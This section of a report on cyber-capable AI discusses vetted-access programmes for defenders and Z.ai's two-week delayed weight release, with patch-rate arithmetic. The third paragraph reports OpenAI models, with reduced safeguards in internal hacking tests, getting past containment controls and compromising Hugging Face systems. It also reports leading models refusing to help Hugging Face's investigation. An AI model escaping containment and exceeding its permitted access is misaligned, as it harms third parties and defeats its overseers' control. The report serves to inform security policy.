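### Vetted access and delayed release

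Withholding recipes is less useful when a model can turn a short notice into a working exploit. Developers have responded by restricting the model itself, in effect the most powerful kind of tool. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", when defenders have an advantage that may be temporary, and urges governments to help them find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities.

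The two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both vet people for defensive security work. OpenAI's Daybreak, which Techzine compares with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, gives selected researchers a specialised model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI also lets security companies build a less restricted version into their own products. In its open-source programme, which SecurityWeek says began with more than 30 projects, researchers check findings and prepare patches before maintainers see them. Through Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program, security professionals and open-source maintainers can apply to have Claude's safeguards adjusted for legitimate defensive work.

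Vetting works only if defenders apply before they need help. In 2026, OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards for internal tests of their hacking skills. The models got past the controls meant to contain them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, leading American models declined to help, so it used the open-weight GLM 5.2, as Axios reported. The American models declined because of the same safeguards that obstruct intruders. The incident also shows that any developer giving out models with weaker safeguards needs to be sure they are well contained.

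Mosk's study of Project Glasswing is the best evidence that vetted access helps defenders find flaws, though Mosk found no clear fall in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. There is no similar study of OpenAI's programmes, and no study measures how many honest applicants a developer rejects or how many dishonest ones it accepts.

Developers of open-weight models can vet users only until they release the model. When Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August 2026, it delayed publishing the model's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also opened a website for disclosing flaws and said its models had found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity. It offered to scan open-source projects if their maintainers asked. Axios reports that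 Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or changed the model after release.

A two-week delay is short compared with the time repairs take. If a patch already existed on the first day, and organisations patched half of the remaining computers every 22 days, about 36% of computers would have the patch by the time anyone could download the model. For products where patching half takes 900 days, only about 1% would have it. Most flaws that partners found during the delay would have had no patch, since even the large firms in Project Glasswing typically took months to fix a reported flaw.
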